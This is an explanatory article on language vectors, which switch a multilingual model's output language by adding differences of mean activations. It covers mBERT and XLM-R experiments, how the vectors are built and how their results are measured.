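# Language vectors: switching a model's output language by adding and subtracting activations

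## What a language vector is and how it is computed

A language vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a multilingual language model's internal state to make it write in a different language, without changing the model's weights or the prompt. To compute the vector, they run the model on ordinary text in two languages, average its internal numbers for each language, and subtract one average from the other. This requires no training or labelled examples. Researchers can use the technique to counter language confusion, where a model answers in a language other than the one the user wrote in or asked for. They can also use it to study whether a model represents language and meaning separately, which may well be the case if the vector changes an answer's language but not its meaning.

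*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 70 questions in 32 languages, describes a prompt that asks in Russian how to develop critical thinking skills and ends with an instruction to respond in English. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answers in Russian anyway. The researchers then remove the instruction and add a vector to the model's internal numbers partway through its computation. This time the model answers in English, starting with "Developing your critical thinking skills is a valuable investment" and continuing with a list of tips.

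Other switches in the benchmark produce less fluent text. A Korean question about managing time gets an English answer that begins "Time management skills to improve". The object comes before the verb, as it does in Korean, so the word order of the question's language seems to have carried over. The rest of the answer is fairly ordinary English advice about setting goals.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

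A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list passes through a stack of layers. Multilingual BERT, a Google model that covers 104 languages, has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token. A token's activation at a given layer is its list of numbers after that layer (many papers call this a "hidden state").

Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the list of numbers it receives. Each token therefore has a running total, called the residual stream, that accumulates from the first layer to the last. The model uses the final total to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine which token it outputs.

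Since the layers work by addition, a researcher can also add numbers to the activation between two layers. The layers above that point then process the altered activation exactly as if the layers below had produced it. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, describe the stack as a sequence of steps, each of which takes the previous step's activation as its input, and steering as an extra term between two steps. They point out that in most published methods for switching language, this term does not depend on the activation it modifies. A language vector is such a term, since it adds the same numbers to every token's activation.

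Research on language vectors uses two kinds of model. A masked-word model, such as multilingual BERT or XLM-R, is trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides of them. It predicts every position at once, so a shift in its activations appears as a word-by-word replacement of the input sentence. A decoder-only model, such as Llama or Qwen, generates text from left to right, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The effect can therefore reinforce itself, because a few words in the new language make further words in that language more likely. A long, fluent answer in German results partly from the vector and partly from the German text the model has already generated.

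### The additive assumption

The method treats an activation as roughly a sum:

h ≈ m + ℓ

Here m is a content part, which depends on what the token means in its sentence, and ℓ is a language part, which is the same for every token of the language. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2019) proposed such a split for whole sentences. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020), by the same researchers, explained why an average might isolate the language part. Meaning varies from one sentence to the next, so it tends to cancel out over many sentences. Function words such as "the" and "of" are frequent in one language and absent from another, so their effect on the average remains.

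Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization*, define the language mean as the average activation at one layer over all the tokens of a corpus. They assume that this average contains information about the language and none about meaning, though they acknowledge that the assumption "seems naive".

Taken literally, it is false. The average over a corpus of football reports contains a good deal of football. What the method needs is weaker: the average content has to be the same in both languages, so that it drops out when one mean is subtracted from the other. If m̄ stands for the average content of a corpus, the language mean is μ = ℓ + m̄, and the difference between two of them is

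μ_target − μ_source = (ℓ_target − ℓ_source) + (m̄_target − m̄_source)

The first bracket is the intended change of language. The second is a difference in subject matter between the two corpora, which the researcher adds to every token along with the first.

To test whether the language part is constant, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser subtracted each language's mean from its sentence vectors and then trained a simple classifier to identify the language. If languages differed only by a constant, and the corpora matched in content, the classifier would do no better than chance, which is below 2% for 73 languages. In the 2020 paper, its accuracy on multilingual BERT fell from 96.0% to 85.3% for sentence vectors that average over tokens. (In the 2019 paper, accuracy for this kind of vector fell much further, from 91.9% to 28.5%.) The researchers conclude that the subtraction removes language-specific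 information "to a great extent", but this is hard to reconcile with the 85.3% accuracy, which suggests that much of that information remains.

A second test in the 2019 paper suggests that a constant shift accounts for only part of the difference between languages. The task was to find a sentence's translation among 3,000 candidates by picking the closest vector. Averaged over 30 language pairs, accuracy was 77.6% with the raw vectors and 83.8% after subtracting each language's mean. It reached 98.3% when the researchers instead fitted a linear projection into English on a small set of translated sentences. Such a projection can rotate and stretch the space as well as shift it.

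Language and content are separable if either can be changed inside the model without changing the other. If the additive picture held exactly, they would be separable in a simple way, because replacing ℓ would leave m unchanged. But separability does not imply the additive picture. A model could keep language and content apart in a more complicated way, and a constant shift would then work poorly.

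### The shift and its settings

The formula for a switch is short:

h′ = h + c(μ_target − μ_source)

The researcher takes the activation h at some layer, adds c times the difference between the target and source language means at that layer, and passes the result h′ to the next layer. The number c is the steering strength. At c = 1, the formula replaces the source language's mean with the target's.

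Computing a language vector requires choosing a layer, because the numbers in an activation play different roles at different depths and each layer therefore has its own means. Liu and colleagues choose the layer by trial, since they could not know in advance which layer's mean would best represent a language. Michaelov and colleagues expect later layers to work best for switching the output language. They base this on several years of research, which they summarise as showing that the input language is most distinct in the early layers and the output language in the late ones, with a more neutral stretch in the middle.

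Methods differ in which token positions they use to compute the means and to add the vector. Liu and colleagues average over every token in the corpus. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the first token of each text in both steps. That token is a start-of-sequence marker, and in a decoder-only model its activation is the same whatever language follows because no words come before it. Michaelov and colleagues modify only the last token, on the view that its activation already contains the relevant information from the tokens before it.

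The strength, c, is the setting that causes the most confusion between studies. Some researchers first scale the vector to length one, so c is the distance the activation moves. Without the scaling, c is a multiple of the distance between the two means. The Russian example from *CLaS-Bench* used a vector scaled to length one, at layer 20, with a strength of 5. Even with scaled vectors, a strength of 5 has a large effect in one model and almost none in another. Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, tried strengths from 1 to 4 on Llama models and from 25 to 100 on Gemma models. At the upper end of their range, the Llama models often produced repetition or empty output, while the Gemma models remained stable even at 100. The researchers attribute this to Gemma's architecture and its larger activations.

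### An example with two numbers

Suppose a model used only two numbers per token, the first for language and the second for content. English "dog" is (2, 5) and "house" is (2, 1). French "chien" is (−2, 5) and "maison" is (−2, 1). If each corpus contains its two words equally often, the English mean is (2, 3) and the French mean is (−2, 3).

The language vector from English to French is (−2, 3) − (2, 3) = (−4, 0). Adding it to "dog" at (2, 5) gives (−2, 5), which is "chien". Adding it to "house" gives "maison". The content cancels in the subtraction because both means have a content number of 3. Averaging alone does not remove it. Adding the vector to "dog" at half strength would give (0, 5), which is midway between the languages and has the same meaning.

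Now suppose three quarters of the French corpus is the word "maison" and the rest is "chien". The French mean moves to (−2, 2), since a quarter of 5 plus three quarters of 1 is 2, and the language vector becomes (−4, −1). Adding it to "dog" gives (−2, 4), which has the right language, but its content is a quarter of the way from "chien" to "maison". Adding it to "house" gives (−2, 0), which is past "maison" and matches no word in the model.

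Raising the strength makes this worse. At c = 2 the content number of "dog" falls to 3, exactly halfway between the two French words, so it no longer favours "chien". Raising the strength to make the switch more reliable also multiplies any difference in subject matter between the corpora. When meaning degrades at high strength in an experiment, the cause may be that the model entangles language with content, or it may only be that the two corpora covered different subjects.

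Parallel sentences, which are translations of one another, largely remove the second explanation. If three quarters of the French side is "maison", then three quarters of the English side is "house". The English mean becomes (2, 2), the French mean is (−2, 2), and the vector is (−4, 0) again. The corpus can be unbalanced in content, as long as both sides have the same imbalance.

Sterz and colleagues use FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages, because they reason that when two texts are translations of each other, the differences between their activations come mostly from how the model encodes the language. They also correct a smaller imbalance by averaging within each sentence before averaging across sentences. In a plain average over tokens, a sentence that breaks into twice as many tokens in one language as in another would count twice as much in the first language.

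The other approach is to use a large amount of unmatched text. *CLaS-Bench* takes 10 million tokens per language from CulturaX, a very large cleaned corpus. That much text reduces random sampling differences between languages, but not systematic ones. If the text available in one language contains more shopping pages and fewer news reports than the text in another, a bigger sample will have the same bias. The Russian switch came from a vector of this kind, so the mismatch is evidently tolerable in at least some cases. But when a study using unmatched text finds that meaning is lost, the mismatch in content could be the cause, a confound that parallel sentences mostly avoid.

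### Three constructions and how they relate

The vector described so far is a pairwise difference, the mean activation for the target language minus the mean for the source language. Liu and colleagues used this form in 2020, as did Michaelov and colleagues and *CLaS-Bench* in 2026. Two other constructions appear in the literature, and they differ from this one less than they appear to.

Cegin and colleagues subtract the mean of all the other languages from the target language's mean, then scale the result to length one. In their method, ReCoVeR, Sterz and colleagues instead subtract the grand mean, which is the average of all the language means, including the target's. They call the grand mean a "content vector" because they reason that whatever all the languages share must be content. Under the additive assumption, the grand mean is the average content plus the average language part, so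 subtracting it removes the content and leaves the target's language part minus the average language part.

The relation is easy to see with a third language. Suppose German has a mean of (3, 3), and English and French keep their means of (2, 3) and (−2, 3). The content number is 3 for all three languages, so it cancels in every construction and we only need to track the language number. The grand mean of the language numbers 2, −2 and 3 is 1.

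| Language | Language number of the mean | Minus the grand mean | Minus the mean of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| French | −2 | −3 | −4.5 |
| German | 3 | 2 | 3 |

To switch from English to French, Sterz and colleagues subtract the English entry from the French one. In the grand-mean column this gives −3 − 1 = −4, the same as the pairwise difference. It has to, because the grand mean g enters both terms and cancels:

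(μ_target − g) − (μ_source − g) = μ_target − μ_source

So for a switch between two known languages, ReCoVeR's vector is the ordinary pairwise difference, computed from parallel text.

The last column of the table is always one and a half times the column before it. In general, take N languages that all carry equal weight. Their means sum to Ng, so the mean of all the languages other than the target is (Ng − μ_target)/(N − 1). Subtracting that from the target's mean gives

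μ_target − (Ng − μ_target)/(N − 1) = N/(N − 1) × (μ_target − g)

The one-against-the-rest vector is the grand-mean vector multiplied by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of languages. The factor is 1.5 for three languages and 1.1 for the 11 languages of Cegin and colleagues. The two vectors are identical after scaling to length one, provided each language has equal weight in the averages. If a researcher instead pools all the tokens of the remaining languages into one average, languages whose text splits into more tokens get more weight, and the match is only approximate.

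The result also depends on whether the vector takes the source language into account. Adding the French grand-mean vector, −3, moves an English token from 2 to −1 and a German token from 3 to 0. Neither reaches French, at −2, because the source language hasn't been subtracted. In this two-number example, a higher strength would make up the shortfall. In a real model, with hundreds or thousands of numbers per token, the vector that ignores the source generally points in a different direction from the pairwise vector, and changing its strength can't correct that. Sterz and colleagues subtract the source language to discourage the model from answering in the language of the prompt.

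The source-free vector can be used even when the source and target languages are the same. If a user writes in Turkish and wants an answer in Turkish, the pairwise difference is zero, so it cannot help if the model drifts into English halfway through its answer. The Turkish mean minus the grand mean is not zero, and Sterz and colleagues add that vector to keep the model in Turkish.

They also stress that adding a new language requires computing only its own mean, without recomputing the vectors for the others. An earlier method for reducing language confusion lacked this advantage because its vectors depended on a classifier for the full set of languages. Including the new language in the grand mean would shift that mean slightly, but this doesn't affect a switch between languages because the grand mean cancels out.

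### Where the method comes from

Arithmetic on meanings is older than the models discussed here. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that vectors for single words support analogies. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Each word had one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appeared in.

Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, applied the idea to language inside a transformer. They reasoned that if the model had a shared multilingual space, the vector from a sentence to its translation should depend on the pair of languages and not on the sentence. They computed this vector for 5,000 pairs of translated sentences and averaged the results at each layer. Then they added the English-to-German average to each English sentence and looked up the nearest German sentence among thousands of candidates.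 It was the correct translation more than half the time in all but the bottom layers, which is far above chance, though the method still missed a good share of the translations.

That experiment compared vectors and produced no text. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser did the same, subtracting the language mean to make sentences from different languages easier to compare. Liu and colleagues also added the target language's mean, then ran the remaining layers of multilingual BERT to predict words.

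For text-generating models, the closest precursor is activation addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). Their method runs a decoder-only model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the activations at one layer. It then scales the difference by a coefficient and adds it to the model's activations on another prompt. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful". Turner and colleagues cite the word analogies as a forerunner, along with image generators in which a certain direction adds a smile to a face.

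A single pair of prompts was enough to compute a sentiment vector. Such a vector retains the peculiarities of the two prompts, which may do little harm for a contrast like love and hate. A language vector should reflect as little as possible of any particular sentence, so researchers who apply the technique to language return to averaging activations over large amounts of text.

The formula does not specify which layers to shift or guarantee how much of the meaning is preserved, and the two-number example shows one way to lose some of it without noticing. Even a clean switch would be hard to interpret. It might show that the model represents language and content separately, or only that a shift in roughly the right direction is enough to make the model write in French.

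## Word-by-word switching in multilingual BERT

The first experiments to change a model's output with a language vector were in 2020 and used multilingual BERT. Switching the language in this model replaces the input word by word, so a reader can check which words changed language and which kept their meaning.

Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020) noted in *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT* that the model gives similar activations to words with similar meanings in different languages. But if one word of an English sentence is hidden, the model is very unlikely to fill the gap with a Chinese word. Its activations must therefore contain information about the language as well as the meaning. The group published this paper in April and a second one, with many of the same results and some new tests, in October.

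### Shifting a whole sentence at one layer

Liu and colleagues used 15 languages, including English, French, Swahili and Urdu. They applied the pairwise shift to every token of a sentence at one layer, without scaling the vector to length one, and took the model's most likely token at each position.

The model sees the whole sentence with no words hidden, so it can usually just repeat each word. The experiment tests whether the shift turns this repetition into a translation. This is easier than filling a gap, because the activation already identifies the word. But the output has one token for each input token, in the original order, so even a perfect switch would produce only a word-for-word gloss.

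The researchers scored the output in two ways. The conversion rate is a token-level form of language adherence, the share of the output that is in the target language:

conversion rate = (tokens found only in the target language) / (all tokens − tokens found in both languages)

If an output of ten tokens contains four commas, four French words and two English words, the rate is 4/(10 − 4), or 67%. The formula leaves out the commas because both languages use them, so an output of 22 commas and one French word would score 100%. It also leaves out every other token that appears in both the French and English sets, which share 3,911 of the French set's 8,552 tokens.

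BLEU-1, the measure of content preservation, is roughly the percentage of output tokens that also appear in a human translation, in any order. A repeated token counts only as many times as it appears in the human translation.

### High conversion, little translation

Liu and colleagues give both scores for 12 language pairs with the shift at layer 10. These are five of them:

| Languages | Conversion rate at strengths 1, 2 and 3 | BLEU-1 at strengths 1, 2 and 3 |
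|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 47.8%, 90.0%, 99.5% | 15.25, 21.51, 15.95 |
| English to Swahili | 15.3%, 97.4%, 100% | 7.96, 7.23, 7.16 |
| English to Greek | 62.1%, 99.1%, 100% | 7.88, 14.91, 19.13 |
| English to French | 41.7%, 75.7%, 96.3% | 8.53, 10.24, 10.65 |
| German to English | 45.2%, 67.3%, 79.5% | 7.34, 7.48, 6.29 |

A strength of 1 converted less than half of the countable tokens in ten of the 12 pairs, though it would have completed the switch if the additive picture held exactly. One likely reason is that the language mean captures only some of what makes a token English. This would fit the finding of Libovický and colleagues that a classifier could still identify most languages after they had subtracted the means. Another likely reason is that the visible English word biases the prediction towards itself. To get near-complete conversion, the researchers had to overshoot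 the target mean by a factor of two or three.

The Swahili row is the clearest sign that converting the output to another language is different from translating it. Between strengths 1 and 3, the output went from about one-seventh Swahili to entirely Swahili, while its overlap with the human translation (BLEU-1) fell slightly. For Greek, the overlap more than doubled. For Chinese, it peaked at strength 2 and then dropped as the last English words disappeared.

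A sample that the researchers picked at random makes the numbers easier to interpret. The input begins "The girl that can help me is all the way across town". The table follows its second sentence through the layer-10 shift, with glosses for the Chinese:

| Target and strength | There | is | no | one | who | can | help | me |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, 1 | There | 是 (is) | 无 (without) | 人 (person) | 人 (person) | can | help | 我 (me) |
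| Chinese, 2 | 他 (he) | 是 (is) | 他 (he) | 人 (person) | 人 (person) | 的 (particle) | 到 (to) | 我 (me) |
| Chinese, 3 | 他 (he) | 是 (is) | 他 (he) | 人 (person) | , | 的 (particle) | 。 | 他 (he) |
| French, 1 | There | est | no | one | qui | can | help | me |
| French, 2 | Il | est | de | seul | qui | pour | aid | me |
| French, 3 | n | n | n | n | , | , | , | , |

At strength 1, the Chinese words are mostly decent translations, but the verb phrase "can help" is still English. Strength 2 removes the remaining English but also much of the meaning. "No" becomes "he", which removes the negation, and the idea of helping is also lost. By strength 3, the model produces mainly the most common Chinese tokens. In French, 15 of the 23 tokens in the full output are commas.

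The sample also shows that BLEU-1 can be a poor guide to meaning. Of the 23 tokens in the full Chinese output, 7 match the human translation at strength 1, 9 at strength 2 and 6 at strength 3. Five of the six matches at strength 3 are full stops or the particle 的, which appears in almost any Chinese text. The French scores are a worse guide, since the average at layer 10 was highest at strength 3, where the sample is mostly commas. The Greek gain might come from correctly translated words or from common ones that happen to match, and BLEU-1 can't distinguish the two.

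Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the translations are not of acceptable quality, but still take the result as strong evidence that the vector manipulates language-specific information. That conclusion seems right. The evidence that meaning survives is much weaker, and it is best at strengths where the language switch is incomplete.

### Hiding the word

Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald (2023), in *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models*, later tested switching on words the model could not see. They trained classifiers to tell the tokens of two languages apart, then hid one word in a sentence and used the classifiers to push the last-layer activation at the gap towards the other language. If the last word of "I ate a cherry" is hidden, a push towards Spanish should make "cereza" (cherry) more likely. If the push preserves content, it should raise the probability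 of "cereza" more than that of an arbitrary Spanish word such as "lápiz" (pencil).

In multilingual BERT, the push towards the target language made the correct translation more likely in 98% of cases, and it made a random word of that language more likely just as often. Both figures are close to the maximum, so they could hide a difference in how much the probabilities rose, but Srinivasan and colleagues report a similar pattern in the average change in probability. In one English sentence, the model's top guesses for the missing word included "friend", "house" and "dream" before the push towards Spanish, and "la", "del" and "más" after it.

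The direction came from classifiers instead of language means, and the push affected only the final layer, so this isn't a replication of the 2020 experiment. Still, a hidden position's activation contains the model's guesses about the missing word, so a clean switch should have turned "friend" into "amigo". The result suggests that the correct translations in the 2020 samples depended heavily on the model seeing the original word.

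### Which layers worked, and what a negative strength does

In April, Liu and colleagues also searched all 12 layers and the three strengths for the setting that gave each language pair its highest BLEU-1. English to Chinese scored highest, with 23.21 at layer 7 and strength 2. English to French reached 12.18 at layer 11 and strength 3. Seven of the 12 pairs peaked at layer 10 or 11, three at layer 7, one at layer 9, and German to English at layer 1. Ten of the 12 pairs peaked at strength 3.

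The researchers conclude that the last few layers may be the best place to separate language from meaning. This fits an earlier result by Pires and colleagues, whose method for matching translated sentences became less accurate in those layers. Pires and colleagues suggested that the model needs more language-specific information there because it is about to predict a word. The results favour late layers but don't show which one is best, because each peak is the best of 36 settings and many of the scores are low and close together. For English to Chinese, the layer-7 score beats the best layer-10 score by less than two points.

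With a negative strength, which moves the activations away from the target language, the output always stayed in the source language. As the strength rose above zero, the output moved to the target language, and tokens from a third language never appeared. Liu and colleagues infer that the direction related to language is "unique".

The absence of third languages is good evidence that the vector does something specific, since a mere disturbance would not be expected to favour Chinese over Greek. The result at negative strength is weaker evidence, because the input was already in English and fully visible, so almost any shift that does not point towards another language would be expected to produce English. Neither observation shows that this vector is the only direction with these effects. That would require testing other directions, and neither paper includes a random-direction control,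 which adds a random vector of the same length.

*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) found that the same kind of shift also produces target-language tokens in another model, XLM-R.

### Side tests of content

If the shift mainly changes language, it should make sentences easier to compare across languages. Liu and colleagues tested this by using each sentence's average activation at layer 8 to find its translation. They compared the shift with centring, which subtracts each language's own mean and adds nothing back.

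On Tatoeba, a collection of translated sentences, the shift improved accuracy for eight of 11 languages. Accuracy for Spanish rose from 64.1% to 67.5%, while accuracy for Vietnamese fell from 61.0% to 51.5%. Centring lowered accuracy for ten languages and left Thai unchanged. On a second dataset, BUCC2018, the shift improved results for all four languages and centring worsened them.

This is odd, because the two methods do nearly the same thing. Write h_s and h_t for a source and a target sentence, and μ_s and μ_t for their language means. Then

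(h_s − μ_s) − (h_t − μ_t) = (h_s + μ_t − μ_s) − h_t

The left side is the gap between the sentences after centring, and the right side is the gap after the shift. They are identical, so a search by straight-line distance would return the same answers with either method. The researchers instead used cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors at the origin. Centring removes a large component that the vectors share, which leaves shorter vectors. Liu and colleagues explain centring's poor results by noting that the same error in the estimated mean turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one.

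That account does not explain why Libovický and colleagues found that centring raised retrieval accuracy on the same model. Both groups used cosine similarity and found layer 8 to be the best, so neither the similarity measure nor the layer explains the disagreement. They used different test sentences and different text to estimate the means, and one of these differences may be responsible. Centring remains a standard baseline, including in *SHIFT* (2026), a method for searching documents in several languages.

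Liu and colleagues also tried to align languages by rotating the space, using a method that needs no dictionary. On Tatoeba, this reduced accuracy to 1.3% or less for every language except French. One possible reason, given in *Cross-lingual Alignment Methods for Multilingual BERT* (2020), is that rotation alone cannot align two languages whose activations have separate centres. The result therefore fits the idea that a shift is part of what separates languages, but the method may simply have failed to find a good rotation.

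The other tests measured whether a model trained on an English task would do better in other languages after a shift. In natural-language inference, the task is to determine whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Liu and colleagues trained multilingual BERT on English examples, then applied the shift at layer 6 when testing it on 11 other languages. Average accuracy rose from 61.80% to 62.24%.

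They tuned the strength separately for each language, with values from 0.2 to 2.0. Vietnamese gained 2.31 points, nearly half of the total improvement, while scores for Spanish and French fell slightly. The researchers suspect the scores fell because Spanish and French share many word pieces with English. Some of these pieces mean the same thing in both languages and others don't, so applying a single vector to all of them may do harm.

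Part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, also improved a little. In Liu and colleagues' October tests, average accuracy over 13 languages was 66.9% without any change, 67.5% with centring and 67.8% with the shift. The shift made no difference to dependency parsing, which involves working out which word each word depends on and how. The average was 50.8% with or without the shift, and 51.2% with centring. Liu and colleagues suggest that differences such as word order matter more for parsing. It is not obvious how adding the same vector at every position could correct word order.

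These results suggest that a moderate shift leaves most of the useful content intact and sometimes makes it slightly easier to use. But these tests mostly used weaker shifts than a near-complete change of output language required. Retrieval used a strength of 1, and most of the tuned strengths for inference were 1 or lower, whereas the language change took a strength of 2 or 3.

### Word analogies without any layers

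Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, applied the same arithmetic to single words. They used the model's embedding table, which holds one fixed vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model looks up each input token in this table before the first layer. After the last layer, it scores the possible output tokens by comparing the final activation with every vector in the table.

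To build a language vector, the researchers sampled words from transcripts of TED talks and averaged the words' vectors from the table. To translate a word, they shifted its vector and ranked the whole vocabulary by how well each entry matched the shifted vector. Neither step runs any text through the model's 12 layers.

They tested this on English words and their translations into 11 languages, using only pairs in which both words are single tokens. That left 2,851 pairs, ranging from 42 for Korean to 452 for Spanish. As a baseline, they looked for the nearest neighbours of the English word without any shift. They also prompted the model with the template "The word 'SOURCE' in LANGUAGE is:" followed by a gap to fill.

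| Method | Correct translation ranked first | In the top 10 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 3.6% | 24.4% | 57.5% |
| Vector arithmetic | 10.5% | 46.3% | 73.7% |
| Template | 44.9% | 70.3% | 84.5% |

The arithmetic ranks the correct word first nearly three times as often as the baseline does, and it improves that word's rank in 89.8% of pairs. The language averages therefore contain useful information even before the first layer. Prompting the model works more than four times as well as the arithmetic, but it depends on the wording, and three of the seven templates tested failed completely.

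Gonen and colleagues conclude that most of the model's translation knowledge "is not linearly decodable", meaning that a fixed linear operation on its vectors cannot recover it. They infer this because the template, which uses the model's full non-linear computation, recovers far more than the arithmetic, which is linear. When they plotted the resulting vectors in two dimensions, those from the template formed clear clusters by target language, while those from the arithmetic were mixed together. They don't claim that nothing is linear, and in a companion experiment they used projection, a linear operation, to remove a language subspace from the model.

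### Does the gap show that the knowledge is non-linear?

The two methods differ in several ways at once. The arithmetic uses only the embedding table, while the template uses all 12 layers, a sentence of context and the name of the target language. If the model builds translations in its middle layers, arithmetic on the embedding table would not recover them, even if they were perfectly linear in those layers.

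Some evidence suggests that layers matter in this way. *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (2020) matched words across languages using BERT models each trained on one language. The average score rose from 0.306 with the embedding table and the first two layers to about 0.40 with eight or more layers. However, the layers don't seem to be enough when the model is given a word without a sentence. *Probing Multilingual BERT for Genetic and Typological Signals* (2020) ran isolated words through multilingual BERT and found that translations matched poorly. The average score was 0.16, on a scale where 1 means that the correct word always comes first, compared with 0.46 for fastText, an older kind of word vector. Part of the template's advantage may therefore come from telling the model what to do.

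The other problem is that adding a constant vector is only the simplest linear operation. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared it with a general linear map for relations between a subject and an object, such as a company and its chief executive. Adding a constant vector predicted the model's answers poorly, while multiplying by a matrix and then adding a vector did much better on most relations. So when adding a constant vector fails, that is weak evidence against linearity.

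The same seems to hold for translation. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) took embedding tables from BERT models trained separately on single languages and aligned them with a rotation learned from a bilingual dictionary. The aligned tables retrieved word translations slightly better than fastText did, although neither model had seen the other's language. For whole sentences in multilingual BERT, the projection fitted by Libovický and colleagues also did much better than centring. Both maps are linear, but they were learned from translated examples, which the arithmetic did not have. Choosing among 3,000 sentences is also easier than choosing among roughly 120,000 tokens.

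Some evidence does favour Gonen and colleagues. *Multilingual Alignment of Contextual Word Representations* (2020) found that multilingual BERT was worse at retrieving words when aligned by rotation than when fine-tuned for alignment. Rotation evidently doesn't capture everything that fine-tuning can, though fine-tuning may add knowledge as well as expose what the model already has.

The size of the gap also depends on the cutoff. The template is 4.3 times as accurate as the arithmetic when only the top-ranked word counts, 1.5 times for the top 10 and 1.15 times for the top 100. In many cases, the arithmetic gets close to the correct word but ranks a few others above it. A fairer test would fit a general linear map to activations from the same layer and sentence that the template uses, then try it on words not used in the fitting. The 10.5% figure measures only what a constant shift recovers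 from the embedding table, so the share of translation knowledge that is linear could be much higher.

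## How languages are arranged inside the model

A switching experiment shows only what a model produces after the shift. When the French output in the 2020 experiments turned into commas, it was impossible to tell from the text whether the vector's direction was slightly wrong, the vector was too large, or adding a vector was the wrong kind of change altogether. Measuring the activations can narrow down the cause.

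An English token's activation is the English mean plus a deviation d, which differs from token to token. A shift to French at strength 1 replaces the mean and keeps the deviation:

μ_English + d → μ_French + d

The shift can only work well if French tokens deviate from their mean in much the same way as English tokens deviate from theirs. If the French deviations were in other directions, or were far larger or smaller, the shift would move English tokens to the right region, but to positions where French tokens never occur.

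Chang, Tu and Bergen tested this in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, using the masked-word model XLM-R, which has 12 layers and represents each token as 768 numbers. They ran web text in 88 languages through the model and collected about 262,000 token activations per language at each layer (somewhat fewer for Javanese and Sundanese).

### Projecting one language onto another

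The activations of one language form a cloud of points in a space with 768 dimensions. The centre of the cloud is the language mean, and the cloud spreads much further in some directions than in others. Chang and colleagues described each language with an affine subspace, which is a flat region that passes through the language mean and extends only along the main directions of spread. A sheet of paper held up in a room is a similar region, with two directions out of the room's three. They gave each language enough directions to cover a fixed share of its variation. The median was 335 directions, and the results were similar for shares from 75% to 99%.

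To project an activation onto a subspace is to move it to the nearest point there. If the columns of a matrix V are the subspace's directions, the formula is

projection of h = μ + VVᵀ(h − μ)

It keeps the part of the deviation along those directions and discards the rest. The researchers did this at one layer and measured the model's perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text worse. A perplexity of 10 is as bad as guessing at random among ten tokens.

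Projecting a language onto its own subspace raised perplexity only slightly, even though it discarded more than half the dimensions. Projecting it onto another language's subspace raised perplexity a lot. That might mean the two languages use different directions, or only that their subspaces pass through different centres. So the researchers moved the other language's subspace, without rotating it, until it passed through the first language's mean, and projected again.

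In the earlier example with two numbers per token, English "dog" was (2, 5) and French "chien" was (−2, 5), so all the English tokens lie on one vertical line and all the French tokens on another. Projecting "dog" onto the French line gives (−2, 5), which is "chien", and a model that receives "chien" will predict English badly. But if we first shift the French line to the English mean, it coincides with the English line, and the projection leaves "dog" unchanged.

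XLM-R's middle layers behaved much like this. After the move, perplexity was only moderately higher than with the language's own subspace. The move made an even bigger difference in deeper layers, which suggests that differences between the languages' means account for more of the gap there. The move changes each projected activation by the same vector, the part of the difference between the two means that lies outside the second language's directions, so adding that vector to the projected activations would repair the same damage.

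### How similar the shapes are

Two clouds can use the same directions and still spread by different amounts along them. To compare the whole shape, Chang and colleagues ignored the means and computed

distance = √(Σ log² λᵢ)

where each λᵢ is the ratio between the two clouds' variances along one axis. Identical clouds have a ratio of 1 on every axis, so the logarithms and the distance are zero.

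The raw distance is hard to interpret, so they calculated how much rotation or scaling would produce the same distance. At layer 8, Spanish and Chinese were as far apart as a cloud and a copy of itself rotated by two degrees, or a copy stretched or squeezed 1.53-fold along each axis. On average over language pairs, the equivalent rotation stayed below five degrees and the equivalent scaling below 1.6-fold in layers 6 to 11.

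The rotation and the scaling are alternative descriptions of the same distance, but they imply quite different errors for a language vector. If French were English rotated by five degrees about its mean, a shifted token would miss its correct position by about 9% of its distance from the mean. If French were English scaled 1.6-fold on every axis, the miss would be between 38% and 60%. Both can produce the same distance because slightly tilting a cloud's longest axis can greatly increase the spread along its shortest ones. Describing the difference as a rotation makes the languages sound almost identical, and more alike than describing it as a scaling does.

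Either way, a single shift is plausible as a first approximation, since the deviations it carries over have roughly the right directions and tolerable sizes. A token that lands near its proper place may still be closest to the right word. A better mapping is also possible, which is consistent with Libovický and colleagues' finding that a fitted projection worked better than subtracting means.

The activations for two languages can form the same shape without matching positions having the same meaning. A symmetrical cloud of points, for example, looks the same after half a turn, even though every point has moved. Chang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which two languages may be distributed alike along an axis that the model uses for different features in each. Similarities in shape therefore have to be checked against the model's predictions.

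### Changing the predicted words

For that check, the researchers listed the tokens that occur at least once per million in each language's web text. Each list had between 3,000 and 24,000 of the 250,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. They excluded 945 tokens that appear in nearly all the languages, mostly punctuation, numbers and one- or two-letter sequences. Then they altered the activations of text in one language, one layer at a time, and counted how many predicted tokens were on the source and target languages' lists.

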